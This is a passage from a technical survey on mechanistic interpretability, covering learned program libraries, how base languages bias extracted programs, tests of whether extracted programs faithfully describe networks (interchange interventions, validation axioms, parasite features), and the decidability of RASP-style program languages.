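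The network avoids this confusion because one of its heads fetches the previous token only within the input. At positions after the separator, the head fetches the separator instead. If a researcher replaced this head with the library's simpler previous-token fetch, the program would give equal weight to 23 and 9.

Testing would catch this error because it affects most inputs. But testing could easily miss an exception that matters on only 1% of inputs, because Huang and colleagues' method accepts a replacement for a table if the program keeps 95% of its match accuracy. The next round of library learning would then count the simplified program as another use of the function, even though the extraction method had put the function there. To prevent this, researchers could keep the original tables and learn new abstractions only from steps extracted without the library's help.

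## Do learned vocabularies remove the researchers' assumptions?

Learned vocabularies remove only some of the researchers' assumptions. Researchers who learn a library no longer have to list every useful function in advance, but they still choose the base language, the tasks and the score used to decide which functions to keep. With a language model, they don't need a list of primitives, but the primitives it tends to produce reflect the human-written code and text it was trained on.

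### Learned functions as abbreviations

A learned abstraction is an abbreviation for code in the base language. Any program that uses the library can be expanded into a base-language program that takes the same steps, so a library built only from "and" and "or" will never contain xor.

The library changes the length of programs. For example, adding xor to the vocabulary of "and", "or" and "not" raises the prior probability of the shortest xor program by a factor of about 1,800, but does not change which functions the language can express.

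Learned abstractions only abbreviate programs that the base language can already express, but abbreviation can matter as much as expressive power. DreamCoder's search would never have reached its sorting program without the learned library, even though the base language could express it. The library still inherits the base language's limits and some of its biases. The search first finds programs that are short in the base language, and compression turns parts of them into abstractions, which make similar programs shorter still. For example, with a pooled vocabulary of arithmetic and Boolean operations, the first program found for xor would be `(a + b) % 2`, and the library would learn that version even if every network in the collection used Boolean steps.

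### How much the choice of language matters

A well-known theorem seems to make the choice of language unimportant. Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov independently proved the invariance theorem in the 1960s. It applies to universal languages, in which one can write any program that a computer can run. Let K_A(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program in language A that produces the output x. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a constant c such that

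|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This holds because an interpreter for B written in A, followed by the shortest B program for x, is an A program that produces x. This A program is longer than the B program only by the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction, so c is roughly the length of the longer interpreter and depends on the two languages but not on x.

For instance, we can turn any program that uses the library function map into a base-language program by putting the definition of map in front of it. In the doubling and subtracting example, that definition has 12 symbols, so the translation adds at most 12 symbols however often the program calls map. This is negligible for a program of 10,000 symbols, but not for the program that doubles a list, which has only 4.

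Programs extracted from networks are usually short as well. Ten symbols from a vocabulary of 32 take 50 bits, while an interpreter can easily take thousands. If the shortest program for one output is more than 2c bits shorter than the shortest program for another, the order is the same in both languages. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for smaller gaps, such as the 9-bit gap between the arithmetic and Boolean programs for xor.

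The theorem also compares only the lengths of programs, so the shortest programs in A and B may be almost equally long and still compute the answer in different ways. More examples don't help researchers choose between two programs with the same outputs, because both fit every example equally well. The choice between them always depends on the prior unless researchers also test intermediate values, even though more data usually make a prior matter less by ruling out most programs.

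Many of the languages used in extraction are not universal, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. For example, changing the ten integer operations in MIPS can make a function impossible to express, not just make its program longer.

### New names and new operations

Compression can add a name for a combination of operations already in the vocabulary, but it can't add a basic operation that the vocabulary lacks.

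In the sorting program that Huang and colleagues extracted, the select operation uses a learned table of scores that favors numbers slightly larger than the current one. No primitive on the researchers' list fits this table, which has 22,500 entries when there are 150 possible numbers. A system like Stitch would treat the whole table as one constant, so it could name an expression that contains the table without explaining the table itself.

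The table seems to reflect something that networks share. Huang and colleagues trained ten sorting networks from different random seeds, and the corresponding tables and output biases had an average correlation of 0.96. But Stitch looks for exact matches, so it would treat ten similar tables as ten different constants. A researcher would have to decide how similar two tables must be to count as the same, and the library would still gain only a label for 22,500 numbers.

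A table has a short definition only in a language with suitable operations. The sorting table has roughly the shape "q − k if k is greater than q, and a low constant otherwise", where q is the current number and k is a number the program might fetch. This formula is short in a language with subtraction, comparison and "if". The researchers' list has no comparison, but it has tables that match numbers with a fixed difference. If the language allowed weighted sums of these tables, a sum of 149 of them, one for each possible difference, could approximate the sorting table. Whether the sorting program needs a new name or a new operation therefore depends on the base language.

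Stitch can name a formula once it appears in several programs. But a researcher, a language model, or a formula search such as PySR has to propose the formula first, and each of these favors some formulas over others.

### Where the assumptions return

Replacing a hand-written list of functions with a learned one leaves at least four other choices in place:

- *The base language.* Even DreamCoder's smallest one included numbers, lists and recursion. For a network, researchers also have to decide which internal values count as bits, integers or continuous quantities.
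- *The tasks.* A function enters the library only if enough programs use it. Michaud and colleagues favored tasks involving majorities, minimums, maximums and absolute values, because they expected networks built from the function max(0, x) to learn these more easily. A library learned from such tasks would partly reflect that expectation.
- *The form of the programs.* Every MIPS program is a loop that updates a fixed set of variables, so compression can find shared update rules but not a different way of organizing the computation.
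- *The scoring rule.* MIPS returns the shortest formula it finds. Even earlier, when it looks for the smallest network, it gives more weight to a shallow output function than to a shallow update function, which favors networks that do more of their work in the hidden state.

A scoring rule can also be the order in which primitives are tried. For each attention table, Huang and colleagues' method first tries the primitive that treats all entries alike, then those that pick out special markers, and then those that match equal values. It accepts the first primitive that preserves enough of the match accuracy. For MLPs, it tries "no-op" first and stops there if match accuracy is above 92%, even if another primitive would fit better.

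Researchers cannot entirely avoid favoring some programs over others, because any finite set of tests is compatible with many programs. But they can write their preferences down and change one at a time to see whether the result changes. This is much harder when a language model proposes the programs.

### Preferences learned from human code

When a language model writes the candidate programs, the program prior is the model's learned tendencies, which come mostly from code and text written by people. Researchers cannot list the assumptions in this prior or remove them one at a time.

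Prompts add further preferences. Hayes and colleagues asked Claude to look for "linguistic patterns" in each attention head. Their examples were positional patterns, such as attention to the previous token, the first token or the token itself; syntactic patterns, such as attention to the main word of a phrase; and mixtures of the two. They also gave Claude access to spaCy and NLTK, two software packages for analyzing language, and functions for matching spaCy's words to GPT-2's tokens. Claude could therefore describe a grammatical pattern in a few lines, but would have had to build an unfamiliar pattern from scratch.

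In BERT, the few heads that programs fitted well tended to match positional and linguistic programs, as in the other models. Hayes and colleagues take this as confirmation that these primitives do not depend on the architecture. But they had asked for such programs in every model, which could also explain the match. Repeating the experiment without the hints and the language packages would help distinguish the two explanations.

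The hints affect which patterns Claude proposes, and so which heads remain unexplained. They do not inflate the scores of individual programs, because a program that puts attention in the wrong place scores badly whether or not a hint suggested it.

The published example prompt also names the head as "L0H1 of GPT2-small". Researchers have published many descriptions of GPT-2's heads, so a language model could in principle recall one instead of inferring the head's function from the data. Removing the label would be a simple precaution.

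Michaud and colleagues present MIPS as free of this problem. They write that it uses no human training data, such as code from GitHub, and can discover algorithms "from scratch without human hints". This is a fair description of how the networks learned, since they were trained only on lists of numbers. It is less accurate for the extraction step, for which people supplied the operations, the loop and the preference for short formulas. But these hints fit on a page, and a researcher could remove one, such as the remainder operation, and run MIPS again.

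### Recalling formulas instead of inferring them

A language model might also recognize a problem and repeat a known answer. Researchers have studied this most directly in equation discovery, where a system has to find the formula behind a set of measurements.

In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) rearranged 100 physics equations that are common in such tests to solve for different variables, which gave 111 less familiar versions. Averaged over several methods and models, success was much lower on these versions than on original equations of the same complexity, even among the simplest ones. GPT-4o mini recovered 7.2% of the rearranged equations without seeing any measurements, although the researchers had tried to exclude problems that a model could solve this way. With measurements, the best method recovered 31.5%. The models are now old, but the gap between familiar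 and unfamiliar forms is still informative.

Other researchers left the equations alone and changed the names:

- Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ACES*, gave Qwen3-32B data from 63 systems that change over time. It recovered 17 of the equations exactly when the prompt included the usual names, but only 2 when the researchers replaced them with generic labels.
- In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), two models recovered all 26 scientific equations when the prompt explained abbreviated variable names. With abstract names, every model did substantially worse.
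- The researchers behind *When Names Disappear* (2025) asked models to predict the output of code on new inputs. The models sometimes gave the output for the old input instead. This became much rarer, and often stopped, when the researchers obscured the names in the code.

Names also carry legitimate information, so a drop in accuracy isn't always a sign of memorized answers. Rearranging an equation isn't a perfect safeguard either. *A-SR* (2026) warns that recognizable pieces can remain, and that a description of the scientific problem can give a model useful clues.

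Language models can still help without seeing the names. In Abhyankar and colleagues' full method, the names stay hidden and the model only chooses which operations PySR may use in each attempt. This method recovered the right form for 26 of 30 systems, compared with 23 when a simple statistical rule made the choices. Each system was run only once, so a difference of three is weak evidence that the model chooses better than the rule.

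*Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a language model adds anything to a fixed vocabulary. It uses 129 equations that combine known scientific terms with newly invented ones. The search builds a formula by adding one term at a time from a list of candidates. In one condition, the list was generated mechanically from standard operations such as powers, sines, exponentials and logarithms, and in another condition, a language model proposed the terms. An equation counts as solved if the formula is within 1% of the correct value on more than 95% of test points.

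| Source of candidate terms | Solved, with variable names | Solved, names hidden from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 77.7% | same list |
| Language model | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| Fixed list and language model | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| Powers and products only | 27.5% | same list |
| Powers and products, and language model | 58.1% | 49.8% |

Adding the language model to the full list made almost no difference. The fixed list also succeeded in 254 of the 257 runs that succeeded with the model's own terms and real names. The model helped a great deal only after the researchers cut the list down to powers and products, and any scientist would know the missing functions.

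For mechanism extraction, this suggests that an open vocabulary can keep researchers from omitting a standard operation, such as the sines and cosines in the network for modular addition, but it gives no evidence that a language model will propose an operation that people have never named. Numerical success is also weak evidence that a formula is right. By a strict test, only 19.8% of the formulas from the fixed list had the correct form.

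### Do we need new words for machine concepts?

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that human words are not enough to understand AI. Their premise is that people and machines form different concepts, so a familiar label can mislead. For example, OpenAI researchers reported in 2017 that one neuron in a language model tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, such as "sentiment-M", as a reminder that it probably differs from the human idea. They also point to AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any person. Other researchers found concepts in it that were new to chess players and taught them to four top grandmasters.

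Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated their idea by adding new words to a language model, training only the list of numbers that represents each new word. One such word lets users control the length of the model's responses. Users can put it in a prompt like any other word, but it has no definition to expand, so it is more like the unnamed table in the sorting program than a library function.

An opposing view is that our existing words are sufficient, because we cannot understand what we cannot describe. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description may exist for any concept, but reply that long descriptions are impractical, as it would be to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". This is close to the case for library learning, since such a word is a useful abbreviation that adds nothing to what the language can express.

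The remaining disagreement is about concepts nobody has described. A name alone does not help much with these, and Hewitt and colleagues agree that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it. They add that a new word succeeds only if the learner can learn the concept it names, as grandmasters could learn the chess concepts.

Researchers have good reason to use shared vocabulary where it works, because people have to connect an explanation to things they already know before they can use it to predict or change what a network does. The network for modular addition used a method that few people would think of, but researchers could describe it in terms of sines and cosines, familiar concepts whose use here was unexpected.

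Hewitt and colleagues' warning about familiar labels still applies to learned libraries, as AutoDoc's misleading descriptions show. But neutral labels reduced the number of tasks LILO's language model solved.

### A test with several base languages

Researchers can measure how much a learned library depends on its base language by repeating the learning with several different ones. A function that appears in every resulting library is less likely to be a product of the base language chosen.

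The table shows how this would work for xor, again counting symbols without brackets. The operation "nand" gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise gives 1. The last column applies Stitch's break-even rule.

| Base operations | Definition of xor | Symbols | Saved per use | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, %, 2 | `(a + b) % 2` | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| and, or, not | `(a or b) and not (a and b)` | 8 | 5 | 2 |
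| nand | `nand(nand(a, nand(a, b)), nand(b, nand(a, b)))` | 11 | 8 | 2 |

If a collection of programs uses xor three times and always writes it the same way, naming it is worthwhile in all three languages. But the definition of xor has different intermediate values in each language, so the test would support xor as a shared function without showing how the networks compute it.

A version for real networks could have five steps:

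1. Choose several base languages that can express the same functions but make different ones short.
2. Extract programs from the networks separately in each language. Translating one set of programs into the other languages would carry over the structure of the first.
3. Run the same compression method on each set.
4. Compare the learned functions by what they compute and which parts of the networks they describe, since their definitions will look different.
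5. Repeat the compression on short programs that solve the same tasks but do not come from networks. A function that also appears there may reflect the tasks instead of the networks.

DreamCoder is a partial precedent because it relearned map and fold after Ellis and colleagues removed them from its base language. EC2 learned a different library from the same base language, so researchers should also vary the compression method.

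The main drawback is that every network needs several extractions. Even with more computing power, the extractions would be limited by the base languages, which are all designed by people. They cannot recover an operation missing from every language unless it combines operations the languages do contain. Researchers should therefore also record which parts of the networks have no short description in any of the languages. If interventions show that one of these parts affects the output, a basic operation may be missing.

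## How can one tell whether a program describes what the network does?

The weakest test of an extracted program is to run it and the network on the same inputs and compare the answers. A stronger test is to replace part of the network with the part of the program that describes it and check whether the answers stay the same. But even a wrong description will pass this test if that part of the network contributes nothing, as with the attention heads that Hayes and colleagues could delete with little effect. Interchange interventions, which swap internal values between runs, can catch this error. The program is wrong if it predicts that a swap will change the answer and the network's answer stays the same.

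### Testing each step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms for judging whether a program describes a network. They divide the network and the program into the same number of steps. A function α translates the network's activations into the program's values, and a function γ translates those values back into activations.

| Axiom | Procedure | What has to agree |
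|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | run the network and the program separately up to step i | internal values after step i |
| Component equivalence | give step i of the program the network's own value from step i − 1 | internal values after step i |
| Prefix replaceability | run the program up to step i, then let the network finish | final outputs |
| Component replaceability | replace only step i of the network | final outputs |

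Each condition has to hold with probability at least 1 − ε, and researchers can estimate ε by counting failures on a sample of inputs. The first two conditions directly test whether the internal values agree, which interchange intervention accuracy does not do because it compares only the final outputs after a swap.

The main case study is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula joins ten clauses with "and", and each clause joins two variables or their negations with "or", as in (a or b) and (b or not c). Each formula has at most five variables, so there are at most 32 ways to assign them true or false. The network answered 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

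The extracted program reads the formula as a list of clauses, tries assignments of true and false, and answers "satisfiable" if any of them works. In the network, 34 neurons test these assignments, and each becomes active for formulas that certain assignments make true. Palumbo and colleagues described these neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists assignments, any one of which activates the neuron. The other is a small decision tree, which can also include assignments that keep the neuron inactive. The table gives the error rates as upper limits of 95% confidence intervals.

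| | List of clauses | Neurons, simple description | Neurons, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal values differ | under 0.01% | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Output changes after replacement | 4.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple description was much worse at predicting which neurons would be active, yet replacing the neurons with it changed the network's answers less. A researcher who checked only outputs would have chosen the less accurate description of the neurons.

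These figures also depend on choices in α and γ. The comparison of clauses treats (a or b) and (b or a) as equal. Without this rule, the error in the first column rises from under 0.01% to 84.9%. For the neurons, α counts any activation above 0.5 as active, but γ sets active neurons to 2. Without this amplification, replacement changed 13.5% of answers with the simple description and 24.9% with the decision trees.

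Testing each step separately can miss errors that build up across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 20%. Palumbo and colleagues showed this by replacing 1% of the clauses in the program's list with random ones. Isolated tests of the later steps gave the same results as before, because they start from the network's own values. But when the program was run from the beginning, its final error rate rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. So a library function that passes its own test in every network can still be part of a program that fails.

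### False matches in a large vocabulary

Suppose that a wrong program has a probability of 0.001 of passing some test by luck. If researchers try 4,000 wrong programs, about as many as Claude wrote for attention heads, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

The 98% figure assumes that the programs pass or fail independently. Near-duplicates tend to pass or fail together, which lowers that figure but leaves the expected number of false matches at 4.

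A larger vocabulary makes false matches more likely because it allows more programs of the same length. If every five-symbol string were a valid but wrong program with a 0.001 chance of passing, we would expect about 3 false matches with a vocabulary of five symbols and 312,500 with fifty. An open vocabulary has no fixed size, but researchers can use the number of candidates the language model wrote instead, provided the model did not see the test inputs.

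A standard argument gives the number of test inputs needed to rule out such luck. If a program disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of inputs, the probability that it survives n random tests without an error is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). There are at most 2ᵇ programs of b bits, so the probability that any bad one survives is less than 2ᵇ × e^(−εn). To keep this below δ, it is enough that

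n ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With ε = δ = 0.01, if a program makes no errors on n inputs, we can be 99% confident that it is wrong on at most 1% of inputs.

| Researchers choose from | Fresh inputs needed |
|---|---|
| One program | about 460 |
| 4,000 fixed programs | about 1,290 |
| All 200-bit programs | about 14,300 |

Inputs are easy to obtain for most small networks, so these numbers are manageable. Researchers can also choose a program using one set of inputs and test only that program on a second set, which then needs only 460 inputs.

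But most extracted programs make some errors, and measuring an error rate takes more data than confirming that it is close to zero. Suppose researchers want to be 99% sure that none of 4,000 programs has a true match accuracy more than one percentage point below its measured accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality has 2ε² in the denominator instead of ε, so they would need about 64,500 inputs.

A learned library can reduce the number of inputs needed by making the program shorter. A program of 40 symbols from a vocabulary of 32 takes 200 bits. Adding 32 abstractions doubles the vocabulary and lengthens each symbol from 5 bits to 6, but if the program shrinks to 10 symbols, it takes only 60 bits, and about 4,600 inputs are enough.

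This saving is legitimate only if researchers fixed the library before they saw the test data. Otherwise they could find a 200-bit program that fits the data, add it to the library as a single symbol, and claim that its length is 6 bits, even though they had chosen it from all the 200-bit programs. A library learned from other networks avoids this problem, but if researchers change it after seeing the test data, they have to count the new definitions towards b.

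The bound also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. For example, the Discrete Transformer's formula for a running total modulo 3 is accurate on every sum that can occur in its task but wrong on the first sum beyond that range. Nor does the bound measure whether the program and the network use the same mechanism, since no number of ordinary inputs can distinguish two programs that always give the same answer.

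### Many explanations of one network

Interventions can distinguish between many programs that have the same outputs, but several programs may still pass the same intervention tests. Méloux and colleagues looked for every explanation of a network trained on XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively.

An initial search for circuits that compute xor without the rest of the network found 85. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which gives 45,543 explanations in all. Such an explanation only has to match the activations and outputs of ordinary runs, so the large number is perhaps unsurprising.

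They then started from the algorithm instead, taking two formulas for xor and looking for groups of neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. This time they required perfect interchange intervention accuracy and found 159 placements, including some for each formula. Even a perfect score under interventions therefore did not determine which formula the network used.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced these numbers, though using more than four made no clear further difference. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its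 last few layers alone.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions. For someone who only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so reliably may be enough. Library learning needs more, because the two xor formulas contain different fragments and would lead to different libraries.

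Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, since simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a single extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the whole state of the network and to give a causal justification for anything it leaves out. Large language models may behave differently from the tiny networks they tested, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why.

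### How freely may researchers match activations to program values?

Suppose a network stores 1/x at the point where a program has x, and x is always positive. Swapping 1/x between two runs has the same effect as swapping x, so an interchange intervention cannot show which of the two a network stores. Palumbo and colleagues point out that restricting α and γ can reveal the difference. If both must be linear, the program with x fails prefix equivalence, because no straight line passes through more than two points of the curve 1/x.

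Without any such limit, the test becomes almost empty. The theorem that Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025, that any network can be matched to any algorithm, rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
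- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The argument relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complex map can compute from them any variable that the algorithm uses. After a swap, the inverse of the map can select activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. A perfect score then gives no information about the network, because the map itself can carry out the algorithm.

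Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the two intermediate comparisons, one for each pair, were hard to find in the network's third layer, but with non-linear maps they seemed to be present in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

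They found the same with Pythia language models on indirect object identification, the sentence-completion task described earlier. Non-linear maps matched an algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, and fairly well to the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task.

A perfect map can be hard to find even if one exists. For one algorithm in the task with pairs, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every type of map, probably because even the non-linear ones were too simple. Maps can also fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. Testing it on new sentences with the original names had not revealed this weakness, so researchers should test a map on inputs that differ systematically from those used to train it.

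Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements a program depends on which maps researchers allow. They defend linear maps as a plausible choice because later layers can easily read a linearly encoded value. In a network trained on the same task with pairs, researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for the two comparisons, but they could separate the comparisons by rotating a layer's activations.

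Linear maps may still be too narrow. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, although in 2025 they knew of no case in which researchers had found a causal variable encoded this way in a pretrained large language model. Some neuroscientists, who face a similar choice when they compare brains with models, think arbitrary linear maps are too permissive. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging the choice of maps by how well the resulting explanations generalize and predict.

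Another option is to compare maps of different complexity. When Sutter and colleagues followed a Pythia model through training, the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start, while the linear map's accuracy rose at roughly the same rate as the model's performance. This makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but the researchers could not formalize this intuition. The linear map also sometimes outperformed the model, so it may have learned part of the task.

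Agreement under interventions also doesn't establish where in the network each of the program's variables is located. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even when agreement is exact, locating the variables requires a further condition that assigns each one a separate block of the network's variables.

### Spurious pathways through linear maps

Using only linear maps does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can connect two unrelated directions in a network's activations and make them look like a single variable.

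Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and one of its layers contains two numbers, c and t. The value of c is 1 if the units digits carry and −1 if they don't, but later layers don't use it. The value of t is normally 0, and later layers add it to the answer.

The layer can also be described by c and w = t − 5c, since the map from (c, t) to (c, w) is linear and invertible. For 27 + 64 = 91, c is 1 and t is 0, so w is −5. In the run on 18 + 11, where nothing carries, c is −1. Swapping in that value of c while keeping w at −5 changes t to w + 5c = −10, and the network outputs 81. A program with a carry step predicts exactly this output, although the network never uses c. If w is instead defined as t − 3.5c, the same swap gives 84.

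Something similar seems to happen in Llama-3.1-8B, which answers over 99% of such sums correctly. Earlier researchers had failed to find a carry variable in it with rotations. Sutter and colleagues added a linear step that affects only two dimensions, and the interventions then worked. Three results suggest that the map had found a spurious pathway:

- Information about the carry lay along one direction, and the direction that changed the answer was at right angles to it. For a genuine variable, the number of a sentence's subject, the two directions could coincide.
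- Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.
- A map of the same kind could use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10.

None of these is conclusive. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, and Llama may still have a carry variable in a non-linear form. But a library function for carrying could have passed an interchange intervention without describing how the model adds.

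In a second experiment, the researchers chose a rule that does not exist in English. They trained a map on Pythia-1B so that the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Swapping "man" for "woman" through this map made plural verbs more likely.

They also proved that such an invertible linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs by some feature, another direction steers the output, and the inputs within each group are close enough together. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. Sun and Toneva use linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector, which would limit how much a map can amplify a weak signal. Rotations don't lengthen vectors either, however, so the result for rotations suggests that this restriction is not a complete solution.

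The finding extends an older dispute. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described interventions that work by activating a pathway normally dormant in the network. Wu and colleagues replied that such an intervention isn't necessarily misleading, since a faithful variable may also extend into directions that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues argue that this defense doesn't apply to parasite features, because the two directions that such a feature connects have no causal relationship in the model. Researchers can look for such cases by removing the supposed variable and checking whether the network still does the task.

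### Finding the inputs where an explanation holds

An interchange intervention accuracy of 78% could mean that a program is slightly unreliable everywhere, or that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to tell the difference:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Choose a variable in the program and a place in the network that may hold it.
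3. Connect two inputs if swapping the value in either direction has the effect that the program predicts. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group, and test the program on those.

The last step matters because choosing the inputs on which a program works is another form of selection.

They tried this on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to compute (A and B) or C, where A, B and C each state that two tokens are equal or different. One location appeared to hold the final answer, but only with 78% accuracy. In the group of inputs where this explanation worked, "A and B" was always false, so the answer was simply C. The location therefore seemed to hold C, and "A and B" had to be a separate variable. Repeating the procedure on "A and B" separated A from B. The result supports (A and B) or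 C over (A or C) and (B or C). Comparing outputs could not have distinguished these formulas, because they are logically equivalent.

One hypothesis about Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was that it finds an item in a list of ten short statements, such as who filled a cup with beer, by using the statement's position. Only 24% of input pairs were connected, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one. A classifier based on the model's internal features picked out new inputs on which the accuracy was 98%.

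A third result is less convincing. A direction in Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to hold the language of a city had an accuracy of 14.3% overall and about 98% within two groups, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. But a swap within either group replaces a language with the same language, so the hypothesis predicts no change, and a location with no effect on the answer would also score well within these groups.

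The method also needs a hypothesis to start from, and Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable. When it finds a clear boundary, researchers could add the condition to the program as an "if" statement and look for a different mechanism on the remaining inputs. The extra symbols would count towards b in the sample bound.

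## What can be proved about a program written in a learned or open vocabulary?

A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones researchers test. For an extracted program, researchers can try to prove that the program does what it should and, separately, that the network gives the same answers as the program. Michaud and colleagues proved that the binary addition program from MIPS is correct for all binary numbers, but their proof did not cover the network that the program came from.

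The two results can be combined. If a program is right on every input, and the network provably agrees with it on at least 95% of inputs, then the network is right on at least 95%.

The choice of vocabulary mainly affects what can be proved about the program. The more a language can express, the fewer questions an algorithm can answer for every program written in it.

### Programs with finitely many states

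Suppose two programs read a string of bits and decide whether it contains an even number of 1s. Program A remembers only "even" or "odd". Program B counts the 1s modulo 4 and answers "even" at 0 and 2. To compare them, we run them side by side and list every pair of states they can reach, which is called the product construction. Reading a 0 changes nothing, and each 1 moves both programs one step:

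(even, 0) → (odd, 1) → (even, 2) → (odd, 3) → (even, 0)

There are only four pairs, and the programs agree in all of them, so they agree on strings of every length. If B instead stopped counting when it reached 3, the string 1111 would lead to the pair (even, 3), where A outputs "even" and B outputs "odd", and the search would find 1111 as a counterexample.

Two programs with m and n states have at most m × n pairs of states, so this comparison is fast for small programs. It works for any MIPS program whose variables are all bits. In principle, it also works for the recurrent network itself. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that a recurrent network that stores D numbers with k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states. But two 32-bit numbers allow 2⁶⁴ states, or about 18 quintillion, which is too many to list. Extraction makes the comparison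 manageable by grouping these states, as with the four clusters in the binary addition network, but then someone has to prove that the grouping is valid for every state the network can reach.

### Programs in versions of RASP

Given two programs in a version of RASP, researchers can write a third that accepts exactly the inputs on which the first two disagree. The first two are equivalent if the third accepts no input. How hard this is to decide depends on what programs in the language can count.

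*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) defines C-RASP, a language in which a program can count the positions so far that meet a condition and compare the counts. For example, it can check whether a string has more a's than b's. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP, with rounded values and no access to positions, expresses exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary C-RASP program accepts any input, as Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved. They showed how to turn equations into programs. With slightly different letters, the string for 3 × 2 = 6 is

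`xxx zzzywwwv zzzywwwv`

The string has three x's, two y's and six z's. A program can check the multiplication by counting. At every y, the number of z's so far minus the number of w's must equal the number of x's, and at every v, the numbers of z's and w's must be equal. Joining such strings can encode any system of polynomial equations in whole numbers. The program accepts some input only if the equations have a solution, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide, for all such systems, whether a solution exists.

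The construction needs counts within counts, and the problem is much easier with a single level of counting. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) shows that if two programs of a simple one-level form use constants no larger than T and are not equivalent, their outputs differ on some string with a length on the order of T². Two such programs can therefore be proved equivalent by checking that they agree on every string up to that length.

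Another restriction lets programs add counts and compare the total with a fixed number, but not compare one count with another. Such a program can check for more than five a's, but not for more a's than b's on strings of any length. Whether a program in this language, C-RASP₊, accepts any string is decidable, although the shortest accepted string can be exponentially longer than the program. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a program accepts any string, it accepts one with a short description. For instance, a program that requires exactly a million a's accepts only one string of a's, which we can write as "a, repeated 1,000,000 times". An algorithm can search for the description instead of the string. This makes the problem NP-complete, so it is as hard in the worst case as deciding whether a logical formula can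 be true, and modern solvers can often do this for large formulas.

Zetzsche and colleagues also show how to translate any C-RASP program into C-RASP₊ if the inputs have a maximum length. Transformers like those Huang and colleagues decompiled have such a maximum, so the undecidability result doesn't rule out comparing programs on the inputs the networks can read. But there can still be an enormous number of these inputs.

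B-RASP restricts attention instead of counting. Each attention step looks only at the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition, and every value is true or false. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) proves that B-RASP is equivalent to linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements about sequences. B-RASP is decidable, but a short program may accept only very long inputs. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe a program that accepts lists of the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order. At each number, it looks back at the previous one to check that the number has increased by 1. With N bits instead of four, the program grows only moderately, but the list has 2ᴺ numbers. A more elaborate version accepts only inputs of length at least 2^(2ᴺ), a 309-digit number when N = 10.

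| Language | Can an algorithm always decide whether a program accepts any input? |
|---|---|
| Finite-state programs | yes, quickly |
| C-RASP₊ | yes, but NP-complete |
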